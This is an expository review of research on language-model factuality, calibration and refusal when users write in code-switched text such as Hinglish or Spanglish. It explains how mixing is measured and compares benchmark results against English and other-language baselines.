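# Factuality, calibration and refusals when users write to language models in code-switched text

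## What code-switched writing is and how reliability is measured

Code-switching is alternating between two or more languages within one conversation, message or sentence. Bilingual people often do it in speech, and many also do it when typing, including to chatbots such as ChatGPT. One example prompt in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, is 论文的introduction怎么写 ("how do I write the introduction of a paper?"), which is in Mandarin with a single English word. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Developers then train the models further to be helpful, honest and safe.

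In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey of the field, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) write that models often get worse at grammar, factual accuracy and safety when languages mix, and they call safeguards built on English data brittle. This is roughly right for some comparisons and wrong for others, depending largely on what the mixed text is compared with and on who or what wrote it.

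### Switching inside a sentence

Here is one short example each from three common mixtures, with the English words in bold.

| Mixture | Sentence | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinglish (Hindi-English) | Bharat ki **capital** kya hai? | India of capital what is | What is the capital of India? |
| Spanglish (Spanish-English) | ¿Me mandas el **link** del **meeting**? | to-me you-send the link of-the meeting | Will you send me the link for the meeting? |
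| Cantonese-English | 你 **book** 咗位未呀? | you book (completed) seat not-yet (question) | Have you booked a table yet? |

In each of these examples, one language supplies the grammar and the other contributes words. Linguists call the first the matrix language and the second the embedded language. Hindi sets the word order of the first sentence and the gender of "capital". The speaker says *ki*, the feminine form of "of", because the Hindi word for capital is feminine. In the third, the English verb "book" takes a Cantonese marker for completed action. English can also be the matrix language, as in this example from *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026): "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set".

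Counting words can misidentify the matrix language. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance from language models, uses Hinglish prompts from a native Hindi-English bilingual. One contains the clause "basic Android app with login and user dashboard chahte hain" ("want a basic Android app with login and user dashboard"). Eight of its ten words are English, but the verb is Hindi and comes at the end, as in Hindi word order. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore built a detector that uses grammatical cues instead of word proportions. It classified 80 of 100 test responses, and on those it agreed with each of two bilingual linguists 93.75% of the time.

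Fluent bilinguals also avoid certain mixtures, such as "la fork", which uses a feminine article although the Spanish word for fork, *tenedor*, is masculine. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people worked through a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the mixing was random or ungrammatical in this way. A test made by swapping words at random may therefore measure how well a model handles odd text rather than how well it handles bilingual users.

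Some writers, including Gupta and colleagues, use "code-switching" for changes of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within one, but most experimenters use the terms interchangeably. Below, "mixed text" means writing that changes language within a sentence, unless stated otherwise. Switching between sentences poses a somewhat different problem, because each sentence is in one language and the difficulty is choosing the language of the reply, as when a user gives an instruction in Korean to edit an English draft. Users also switch between turns of a conversation. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, by Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, tested five leading models on this and found that task accuracy stayed stable, though the models differed in which language they answered in.

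A model can also switch languages when the user doesn't want it to. For example, a user may write in Korean and get a reply in English, or in Korean with a stray Russian word. Researchers call this "language confusion", and *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* calls it "unintended code-switching". It is a fault in the output and can happen whether or not the user mixed languages.

### Why the spelling matters

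Many people type Hindi online in Latin letters instead of the Devanagari script. They have no agreed spelling, so the word for "no" appears as *nahi*, *nahin* and *nahee*. Before a model processes a sentence, a tokeniser splits the words into pieces that it has stored. Gupta and colleagues point out that variable spelling makes these splits less predictable. People write Hinglish in both scripts, and *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of 376,000 hand-annotated items, covers both.

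The choice of script also differs by language. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeMixQA, a benchmark that puts short factual questions into mixed text. It has both romanised and native-script versions for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, but keeps Chinese, Japanese and Korean in their own scripts because people who mix those languages with English normally write them that way.

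Hinglish can differ from Hindi in both language and script. "Bharat ki capital kya hai?" changes the language of only one word in भारत की राजधानी क्या है? but the script of all five, so either change could explain a difference in a model's performance. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency …*, which introduced the IndicKLAR benchmark. They tested native-script questions, the same questions transliterated into Latin letters, and mixed versions that added English words but kept the Indian words in Indian script. Transliteration improved accuracy over native script, but the mixed versions beat both by 10–20%. In that experiment, adding English words affected accuracy more than changing the script.

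### How mixed is a sentence?

Two scores are in common use, and Winata and colleagues report both. The Code-Mixing Index (CMI) combines the number of words outside the dominant language with the number of changes. The switch-point fraction uses the changes alone:

CMI = (N − M + P) / N

Switch-point fraction = P / (N − 1)

N is the number of words, M is the number of words in the most-used language, and P is the number of switch points, where two neighbouring words belong to different languages. A sentence of N words has N − 1 boundaries between neighbouring words, so the second denominator is N − 1.

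"Bharat ki capital kya hai?" has five words, four Hindi and one English. The language changes before and after "capital", so P is 2. The CMI is (5 − 4 + 2) / 5 = 0.6 and the switch-point fraction is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

These scores can depend heavily on how a single word is labelled. Replacing "Bharat" with "India", as many Hindi speakers would, and labelling it English lowers M to 3, raises P to 3 and increases the CMI from 0.6 to 1.0. If "India" is labelled Hindi instead, the score stays at 0.6. The index can also exceed 1, since a ten-word sentence that alternates between two languages at every word scores (10 − 5 + 9) / 10 = 1.4.

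Papers also use different formulas for CMI. *IndicTalk* (2026), a corpus of generated conversations in nine Indian languages, has an average CMI of 37.81 under an older definition by Das and Gambäck, which is expressed as a percentage and ignores switch points. The question about India's capital scores 20 under that definition but would score 60 under the formula above multiplied by 100, so rescaling does not make the two comparable. No version of the index measures how natural the switching is, so "el fork" and "la fork" get the same score.

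### How people mix languages with chatbots

Evidence on how common code-switching is among users is limited. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that most active users on ChatGPT's consumer plans now use languages other than English, but not how many of them mix languages. Oh and colleagues found 335 mixed Korean-English conversations to analyse in a later, larger release of WildChat. Two studies have observed people more closely.

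In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 students at universities in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento on Aruba), in daily life. Each student had two five-minute typed chats with a chatbot, the first about university life and the second about local food and culture. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 for 18 students and on Llama 4 Maverick for the other 24. The researchers recorded a switch whenever the main language of a student's message differed from that of their previous message.

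In the GPT group, 28% of students switched languages at least once in the first chat and 67% did in the second. In the Llama group, 54% switched in the first chat and 42% in the second. Students were not randomly assigned to a model, so the difference between groups is weak evidence about the models. The median number of switches per chat ranged from 0 to 1.5. Students wrote mostly in English throughout, but the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 15% to 24% when the topic changed to culture. This rise was statistically significant only in the GPT group.

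Only 13 of 479 messages mixed languages, with the share ranging from 1.6% to 3.2% depending on the group and the chat. The design probably kept the number low. The chatbot always opened in English and was instructed to reply entirely in the language of the latest message, and the students' messages averaged only about six to eleven words. Students who rated themselves more familiar with AI switched less, which the researchers suggest may be because they had learnt that English gets better results.

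*When Language Learners Code-Switch* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. It recorded 39 Korean university students who practised spoken English with a GPT-4o conversation partner for six weeks. Of the learners' switches, 96.2% fell within a sentence. A typical one is "I'm trying to write a 자기소개서" (a personal statement), where English is the matrix language and Korean is inserted. The insertions averaged 1.42 words and were usually nouns. Learners switched most often to name something Korean, such as a dish or a holiday (44.4% of cases). They explicitly signalled that they lacked the English word in only 3.1% of cases.

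But 96.2% is a share of switches, and only 7.2% of the learners' utterances contained one. The rate was 12.0% when the partner had announced that it spoke Korean and 3.4% when it claimed to know only English. Park and colleagues also counted an utterance as switched only if it contained both languages, so they did not count a turn wholly in Korean, whereas the Caribbean study defined a switch as a change of language for a whole turn. The comparable figures are 7.2% of utterances and roughly 3% of messages, which are not far apart given that one group was speaking and the other typing.

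Park and colleagues then had newer models play the learners. Given only a persona, GPT-6.1 Sol switched in 76.4% of its turns and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73.3%, about ten times the human rate. The switches also differed in where they occurred, with just 49.0% and 68.1% of them inside a sentence. This matters for most of the experiments below because they use synthetic mixed text, made by a program or a model, and model-written text can differ noticeably from how bilinguals talk.

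People may still like mixing languages with chatbots. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) describes an experiment with a Hindi-English chatbot that a person secretly operated. Bilingual users preferred a bot that could mix languages, and liked it even more when it mixed them the way they did.

### Right answers, confidence and refusals

Factuality is whether the factual statements in an answer are true. An answer to "Bharat ki capital kya hai?" is correct if it gives New Delhi. If a model abstains, meaning that it says it does not know, on four questions out of ten and gets five of the other six right, its accuracy is 50% over all the questions and 83% over those it attempted. A paper may report either figure.

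Refusal, unlike abstention, means declining a request because it looks harmful. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Tests of refusal need both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything in Hinglish would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

A model can express doubt without declining to answer. It may hedge ("I think", "probably") or state a number ("I am 80% sure"), which researchers call verbalised confidence. Its internal confidence, the probability it assigns to each piece of text it produces, may differ from what it states. Hedges are hard to count in mixed-language replies. A word list that includes "perhaps" but not *shayad*, its Hindi equivalent, will make a Hinglish answer look more certain than it is.

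Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. With ten invented answers:

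| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 0.7 | right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 0.5 | right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. The danger with mixed text is that the model can become less accurate without becoming less confident. If it answers the same ten questions in mixed form with the same confidence, but gets one fewer right in the top group and one fewer in the middle group, the gaps grow to 0.40 and 0.45 and the ECE to 0.34. The increase of 0.20 equals the loss in accuracy, two answers in ten.

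AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, counting ties as halves, for an AUROC of 0.625. If the model lowered every confidence by 0.2, the ECE would fall to 0.06, but the AUROC would not change because the order would stay the same. Uniform overconfidence is therefore fairly easy to fix by rescaling. An AUROC near 0.5 is a more serious problem because rescaling does not change how the answers are ranked.

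### Two baselines

Every result on code-switched text needs two single-language baselines, one with the same questions entirely in English and one with them entirely in the user's other language. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions in Hinglish, 80% in English and 40% in Hindi. Mixing appears to hurt accuracy when compared with the English baseline, but to help when compared with the Hindi one.

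Mazumder and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline language matters. In the models they tested, mixing languages lowered accuracy slightly compared with English but raised it greatly compared with the users' other languages. They asked nine small open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families about simple facts in eleven Indian languages. GPT-5.3 Instant produced the mixed versions of the questions, and native speakers checked them. Accuracy on the mixed questions was on average within about 0.05 of accuracy in English, while accuracy on questions wholly in the Indian language was as much as 0.50 below English.

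Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, found a very different pattern with questions about a supplied passage. Llama 3.1 8B gave faithful answers, meaning ones worded closely enough to the reference, 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. Because the Hindi and Hinglish rates were nearly equal, mixing did not add to the drop from English. A comparison with English alone would have wrongly attributed the 62-point drop to mixing. Singh made the Hinglish synthetically by replacing Hindi content words with English translations from a bilingual dictionary.

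A baseline can still mislead if the model already fails on nearly all of it. In the same experiment, Mistral 7B scored 60.9% in English but under 1% in both Hindi and Hinglish. Its Hindi score was so low that mixing languages could hardly reduce it further. The questions also have to match. Singh derived each of the 2,242 Hinglish items from a Hindi one, so those two sets match item for item, but the English set has only 1,190 items, and some of the gap between English and the other two may come from the questions instead of the language.

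## Short factual questions in sixteen mixed varieties

CodeMixQA, a benchmark Winata and colleagues released in January 2026, mixes English with twelve other languages: Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Marathi, Spanish, Toba Batak (spoken in Sumatra) and Urdu. Romanised versions of four of these bring the total to sixteen varieties. A model wrote all the mixed text, and the only single-language baseline is English. A later study added single-language baselines for nine of the other languages.

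### Making the questions

The questions come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 that OpenAI published with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose sources disagreed. They also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. The remaining questions are deliberately obscure, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. Models have to answer from memory, because they get nearly everything right with web search. The low scores below therefore partly reflect the choice of questions.

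GPT-5.2 rewrote every question in four ways for each variety, producing 64,000 rewrites. The "random" prompt told it to force switches between languages, and the "selective" prompt asked for natural mixing. The other two prompts added an instruction to the selective prompt to follow either English grammar or the other language's grammar. Below is the start of each version of one Italian-English question about when Howard Staunton won a chess match, with an annotator's rating of how natural the full question sounds.

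| Method | Start of the question | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | In che year did Howard Staunton win il match di scacchi | 2 |
| Selective | In che anno Howard Staunton vinse la partita a scacchi | 5 |
| English grammar | In what year did Howard Staunton vincere la chess match | 1 |
| Italian grammar | In che anno Howard Staunton vinse il match di scacchi | 5 |

Some of the "mixed" questions are hardly mixed. In the Italian example, the selective version is entirely in Italian, and the only English word in the Italian-grammar version is "match", which Italians use anyway. In a Chinese-English example, GPT-5.2 left the question entirely in English. The two grammar-forced French examples follow the opposite grammar from their labels.

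Some rewrites are no longer questions. One original asks for the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Instead of rewriting the question for the random version in romanised Urdu, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could not answer because she might be a private individual. The benchmark's examples include this refusal as if it were a mixed question, and no model could work out the answer from it. The Urdu annotator found other items where GPT-5.2 had answered the question or left it in English.

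### How far the scores fell

Winata and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and ten open-weight models. Four of the eleven appear here, with scores out of 100 averaged over the four rewriting methods.

| Question text | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 30B A3B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.1 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 19.5 |
| Spanish-English | 37.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 | 17.6 |
| Hindi-English, Devanagari | 37.4 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
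| Hindi-English, romanised | 37.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| Chinese-English | 36.2 | 24.7 | 20.3 | 16.9 |
| All sixteen varieties | 36.8 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 17.2 |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of about 11% relative to the original score. The mean over all eleven models fell from 16.9 to 14.6, a loss of 2.3 points. Averaging the eleven relative losses gives about 12%. GPT-4.1 lost 3.3 points, or 8% of its English score, and GPT-OSS 120B lost 6.1 points, or 21%.

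The average also includes models whose English scores were already so low that they could not fall far. Olmo 3 7B scored only 5.4 in English, and Qwen3 4B went from 8.40 to 8.38. All eleven models scored lower on mixed text than in English, though two of them by only a few hundredths of a point. Small differences between language pairs are less reliable, because a score near 40 on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The table is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4.1 handles Spanglish better than Hinglish.

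Faulty rewrites probably explain only some of the loss. For Spanish, Korean and Chinese, annotators gave every rewriting method at least 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but GPT-4.1 scored two to four points below its English score. Its lowest score, 33.6, was in Toba Batak, where the ratings for meaning were only 2.5 to 2.7. That score may be due to the model's weakness in the language or to badly written questions.

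### Abstention and the F1 score

The main results are labelled "F1", a name for several different measures. In SimpleQA, a grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. F1 is then the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all the questions and one over those the model attempted. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, the accuracies are C/N and C/A, and the formula simplifies to:

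F1 = 2C / (N + A)

Abstaining reduces A, so it can raise F1 even if the model gets fewer answers right. Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 37 | 53 | 10 | 74 / 190 = 0.389 |
| Model B | 35 | 35 | 30 | 70 / 170 = 0.412 |

Model B either has slightly less knowledge or guesses less often, but it gives 18 fewer false answers and scores higher. This may be a sensible way to reward caution, but F1 alone does not show why a model got its score. In Haas and colleagues' English results, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and got about 16% of the full set wrong, while Gemini attempted 96.9% and got about 69% wrong.

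It is unclear whether CodeMixQA uses this F1. Winata and colleagues give no formula, and they call the same figures "accuracy" in their appendix. The grading prompt has SimpleQA's three categories, which suggests SimpleQA's F1. But all eleven English scores, given to two decimal places, end in zero, as percentages of 1,000 questions always would. The scores could therefore be plain accuracy, although F1 scores first rounded to one decimal place would also end in zero.

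Haas and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 attempted 99.3% of the questions in English, so its F1 (39.9) and accuracy (39.8) were nearly the same. CodeMixQA's results do not include the attempt rate for mixed text. Suppose the model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong in English, then drops to an F1 of about 37 on mixed text. It could have 37 right and 63 wrong, which is three more false answers than in English, or 33 right, 47 wrong and 20 unanswered, which is thirteen fewer. The number of false answers is just as uncertain if the score is plain accuracy. CodeMixQA therefore shows that models give fewer correct answers, or at least score worse, when English questions become mixed, but not whether they make more false statements.

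### The other baseline, and newer models

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, supplied the missing baseline in June 2026. They took 320 CodeMixQA items in each of nine languages and had a Qwen model translate the English originals fully into the other language. Three models that they reached through an online service scored as follows, averaged over all nine languages and the four rewriting methods:

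| Model | English | Mixed | Other language alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 20.8 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

All three models scored between their English and other-language results when the text was mixed. Gemini scored 7.6 points lower on mixed text than on English and 11.4 points higher than on the other language. Mazumder and colleagues found a similar pattern for Indian languages, though their scores on mixed questions were much closer to those on English.

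These scores aren't comparable with CodeMixQA's, because this "F1" measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Hibbett's university was the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The correct answer "UMass Amherst" scores only 0.33 because it shares just one word with the reference, while the wrong answer "University of Massachusetts Boston" scores 0.75. The prompt also required answers in English, so a model that answered a Hindi question correctly in Hindi would usually score zero. This may exaggerate how badly models do in the other language, since they are probably more likely to answer in Hindi when the question is entirely in Hindi than when it is mixed.

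The ordering was also less consistent in the open-weight models, which Park, Yoon and colleagues examined more closely. Seven of the ten scored higher on questions that combined the other language's grammar with some English words than on questions wholly in that language. The other three, all from the Qwen family, scored lower on the mixed questions. Neither study included any of the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.4-mini lost the fewest points of the three newer models, but one small model is not enough to show a trend.

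### Latin letters and reasoning errors

Writing the mixed questions in Latin letters raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Llama 3.3 70B improved in all four languages, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. GPT-OSS 120B lost 4.3 points in Bengali, 4.8 in Marathi and 1.8 in Hindi, while its Urdu score barely changed. GPT-4.1's scores changed by less than 0.7 points in every case.

The native speakers found the romanised Urdu and Marathi more natural than the native-script versions, but the Hindi annotator rated Devanagari slightly higher. The same annotator said that people mostly use Latin letters when they mix Hindi and English informally. So a fluent sentence in Devanagari can get a high rating even though few people would type it to a chatbot.

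Winata and colleagues also looked at reasoning traces, the working that some models write before answering. The traces were in English even when most of the question was not. They used GPT-OSS 120B to label the errors in Qwen3 30B A3B's traces, with nine categories. It found more errors for mixed questions than for English ones, though the increase was much smaller for romanised text. The most common errors were unsupported claims, conclusions that did not follow and ambiguous facts.

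This is fairly weak evidence about how the reasoning goes wrong. SimpleQA questions test memory, and a fact recalled from memory will often look like an unsupported claim. GPT-OSS 120B also had to read the mixed questions to judge the traces, and it scored a fifth lower on such questions than on English ones, so some of the extra errors may be its own. Qwen3 30B A3B had fewer labelled errors on romanised questions than on native-script ones, but its scores on them were lower in three of the four languages and almost equal in Hindi.

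### Natural text and high scores

Annotators rated 100 questions per method in each variety, usually with one annotator per language. Models scored lowest on questions from the annotators' favourite method and highest on those from their least favourite. The table also gives the average Code-Mixing Index (CMI) over the twelve language pairs and a second average score that excludes GPT-OSS 20B and 120B.

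| Method | CMI | Naturalness | Score, eleven models | Score without GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English grammar | 0.65 | 2.99 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Random | 0.62 | 3.53 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Selective | 0.60 | 3.68 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| Other language's grammar | 0.53 | 3.88 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

Winata and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but in their data the best and worst methods differ by only half a point. Almost all of that difference comes from the two GPT-OSS models. Without them, the four averages are within 0.1 of each other.

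Japanese accounts for an unusually large part of the GPT-OSS result. GPT-OSS 20B scored 26.0 on Japanese-English questions with English grammar, higher than its 22.3 in plain English, and 13.0 on those with Japanese grammar. One likely reason is that some of the questions with English grammar are almost entirely English. The printed example is a complete English sentence with the Japanese question ending ですか attached.

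GPT-4.1 shows no consistent trade-off. In Spanglish, Spanish grammar produced both the most natural questions (4.71 out of 5) and the highest score:

| Spanish-English method | Naturalness | GPT-4.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish grammar | 4.71 | 38.6 |
| Selective | 4.52 | 37.9 |
| Random | 4.41 | 37.3 |
| English grammar | 4.02 | 37.8 |

Even the best of these is below the English baseline of 40.1. The Spanish annotators disliked questions in which English and Spanish structures conflict, such as "In which año did", but they didn't object to English words in themselves. In Devanagari Hindi-English, GPT-4.1 also scored higher with Hindi grammar (38.6) than with English grammar (35.7), but in Korean-English it scored lower with Korean grammar (35.3) than with English grammar (38.7).

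Park, Yoon and colleagues found a larger and more consistent gap. Their ten open-weight models averaged 11.3 with English grammar and 8.7 with the other language's grammar, and all ten did better with English. Requiring answers in English may have widened the gap, but its presence in all ten models suggests that it isn't limited to GPT-OSS. People who keep their own language's grammar, as most Hinglish speakers do, may therefore get somewhat worse answers than a test built on English sentences suggests.

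### Does denser mixing help?

Winata and colleagues also conclude that models cope better when the mixing is denser. By CMI, the densest method scores highest and the least dense scores lowest, but the densest is also the one that forces English grammar, so either could be responsible. The two methods that force neither grammar are a slightly cleaner comparison. Random switching is denser than selective switching and scores 0.07 points lower, but a difference that small means very little.

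Three languages help to separate the explanations, because in Hindi, Marathi and Urdu the English-grammar text is the less dense of the two. If density matters most, models should do better there with the other language's grammar. These are the average scores of all eleven models on the native-script questions:

| Language | CMI, English grammar | CMI, other grammar | Score, English grammar | Score, other grammar |
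|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.35 | 0.54 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Marathi | 0.67 | 0.72 | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| Urdu | 0.61 | 0.68 | 14.7 | 13.6 |

Hindi, which has by far the largest difference in density, fits the density explanation, while Marathi and Urdu fit the grammar explanation. Three languages are too few to decide between the two, but density alone clearly doesn't predict the scores.

Another complication is that CMI does not measure how much of a question is in English. A Japanese question with one English word and an English question with one Japanese word can have the same CMI, but the second is surely easier for a model trained mostly on English. In Park, Yoon and colleagues' sample, English made up 59% of the tokens (the pieces a model splits text into) in questions with English grammar and 40% in the others.

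The researchers tested how much this mattered by looking at the models' internal representations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads a question. They measured whether the representation of each mixed question was closer to that of its English version or its other-language version. Questions with English grammar were closer to English. When the researchers kept only questions that were 45–55% English, the difference between the two grammars shrank by about 70% in both models they checked, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Most of the apparent effect of grammar was therefore tied to the amount of English. They did not repeat this check on the answer scores, so it is still unknown how much each factor affects accuracy.

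## English words inside another language, and the reverse

Mixing languages lowered accuracy relative to English in one experiment and raised it relative to Indian languages in another. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put foreign nouns into English questions, and all eight models they tested became less accurate. Mazumder and colleagues put English words into questions in Indian languages, and accuracy rose almost to the English level. Both teams used synthetic mixed text. Mohamed and colleagues also ran their test in reverse, and their results suggest that the choice of baseline explains most of the difference between the two findings.

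### Swapping nouns in both directions

Mohamed and colleagues mixed English with Arabic, Chinese, French and German, using three tests that exist in several languages. Belebele consists of questions about short passages, MMLU of exam questions in 57 subjects, and XNLI of questions about how one sentence relates logically to another.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the mixed text in two steps. It first replaced the nouns in a sentence with blanks, then filled each blank with the matching word from a translation. The rules allowed a swap only where the sentence stayed grammatical. A second version swapped random words instead. GPT-4o compared samples of Claude's text with the output of an older method based on word alignment, and preferred Claude's for every language. Nouns are a realistic choice, since the Korean learners of English described earlier also inserted mostly nouns.

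The Arabic results show both directions side by side. Accuracy is an average over the three tests, weighted by test size. All six models date from 2024.

| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
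| ALLaM 7B (built for Arabic) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In every row, both mixed scores lie between the English and Arabic scores, and in four of the six rows the two mixed scores are within 0.01 of each other. Mistral 7B lost 0.10 when Arabic nouns went into English text and gained 0.13 when English nouns went into Arabic text, but the two resulting scores were nearly equal. The changes went in opposite directions because the model started from a much higher score in English than in Arabic.

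Mixing itself seems to lower scores slightly, which shows up when a model is good at both languages. Qwen 72B scored 0.69 in English and 0.68 in French, but 0.65 on English with French nouns. It also scored below both single languages on English with German or Chinese nouns, as Llama 70B did with French or German ones, though sometimes by only 0.01. None of the smaller models scored below both languages, but their scores in the other language were low enough to hide such an effect. English nouns in French text did not visibly lower the scores of the two large models, which both stayed at 0.68, perhaps because they were trained on more French text with English words in it than the reverse.

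Random swaps mostly did no more damage than grammatical noun swaps, though Mohamed and colleagues had expected them to. Llama 70B scored 0.67–0.68 with random swaps and 0.66–0.67 with noun swaps. The only clear exception was Llama 3.2 3B with German words, which scored 0.43 with random swaps and 0.47 with noun swaps. This is weak evidence that grammar doesn't matter, because a random swap will often replace a word like "the" or "of", which carries less of the meaning than a noun. Adding more languages made little further difference. On MMLU, Llama 70B fell from 0.77 in English to 0.72 with a mixture of Arabic and Chinese nouns, and to 0.70 with nouns from all four languages.

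### Warning the model, or training it

The researchers tried two remedies for the loss in English text. The first was an instruction before each question explaining that the question mixed English with another language. This helped the Qwen models and harmed the Llama ones. Qwen 72B rose from 0.65–0.66 to 0.70–0.72, while Llama 70B fell from 0.66 to 0.53 with Arabic nouns and from 0.67 to 0.50 with Chinese ones.

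Qwen 72B's new scores are above its 0.69 in plain English, but the English score comes from the original test, which had no added instruction. The instruction may have improved the model's answers in general, so the higher scores don't show that it understood mixed text better than English. Llama's lower scores are also hard to attribute to poorer comprehension, since the questions had not changed. The extra text may have disturbed how the model chose among the options.

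The second remedy was fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Mohamed and colleagues trained Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples from translated TED talks. Although the training task was to write mixed text from a sentence and its translation, not to answer questions, accuracy on mixed questions rose by 0.03 to 0.04. With Arabic nouns, accuracy rose from 0.48 to about 0.52, compared with 0.59 in English. Mohamed and colleagues (2026) call the gains "modest but reliable" in the abstract of the version published in July 2026. That seems fair, although the 2025 version reports fine-tuning for only this model.

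### Almost as accurate as English

IndicKLAR, the benchmark from Mazumder and colleagues, contains 2,619 facts of 20 kinds, such as a country's official language or the location of a capital. Each fact appears in English and 18 Indian languages, and 11 of those languages also have mixed versions.

On average, the mixed questions came within about 0.05 of the English score, a much fuller recovery than in other experiments. One way to compare them is to work out how much of the gap between the two languages mixing closes:

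Gap closed = (mixed − other language) / (English − other language)

Mazumder and colleagues give exact scores on code-mixed text for Sarvam-1 (2024), a model trained for Indian languages. The CodeMixQA figures below come from Park, Yoon and colleagues, who averaged the scores of ten open-weight models across nine languages. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Model | Grammar of the mixed text | Other language | Mixed | English | Gap closed |
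|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicKLAR | Sarvam-1 | Hindi | 43.9 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 97% |
| IndicKLAR | Sarvam-1 | Telugu | 59.6 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 97% |
| Belebele, MMLU, XNLI | Mistral 7B | Arabic | 35 | 48 | 57 | 59% |
| Belebele, MMLU, XNLI | Llama 3.1 70B | Arabic | 61 | 66 | 70 | 56% |
| CodeMixQA sample | Ten models | English | 6.7 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 57% |
| CodeMixQA sample | Ten models | Other language | 6.7 | 8.7 | 14.8 | 25% |

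Both tests put English words into another language's grammar, but mixing closed 97% of the gap for Sarvam-1 and 25% for the ten models. Different models and languages may explain some of this difference, but the way IndicKLAR's questions work probably explains more.

### What an IndicKLAR question contains

GPT-5.3 Instant wrote templates for the mixed questions, each with a slot for a name. It started from the English question and used the Indian-language template as a guide to the grammar. A Hindi-English question made this way would look roughly like "Kingdom of Sicily की official language क्या है?" Only the small grammatical words are in Hindi. The name and what is being asked about it are in English, and a model can probably work out the question from those alone.

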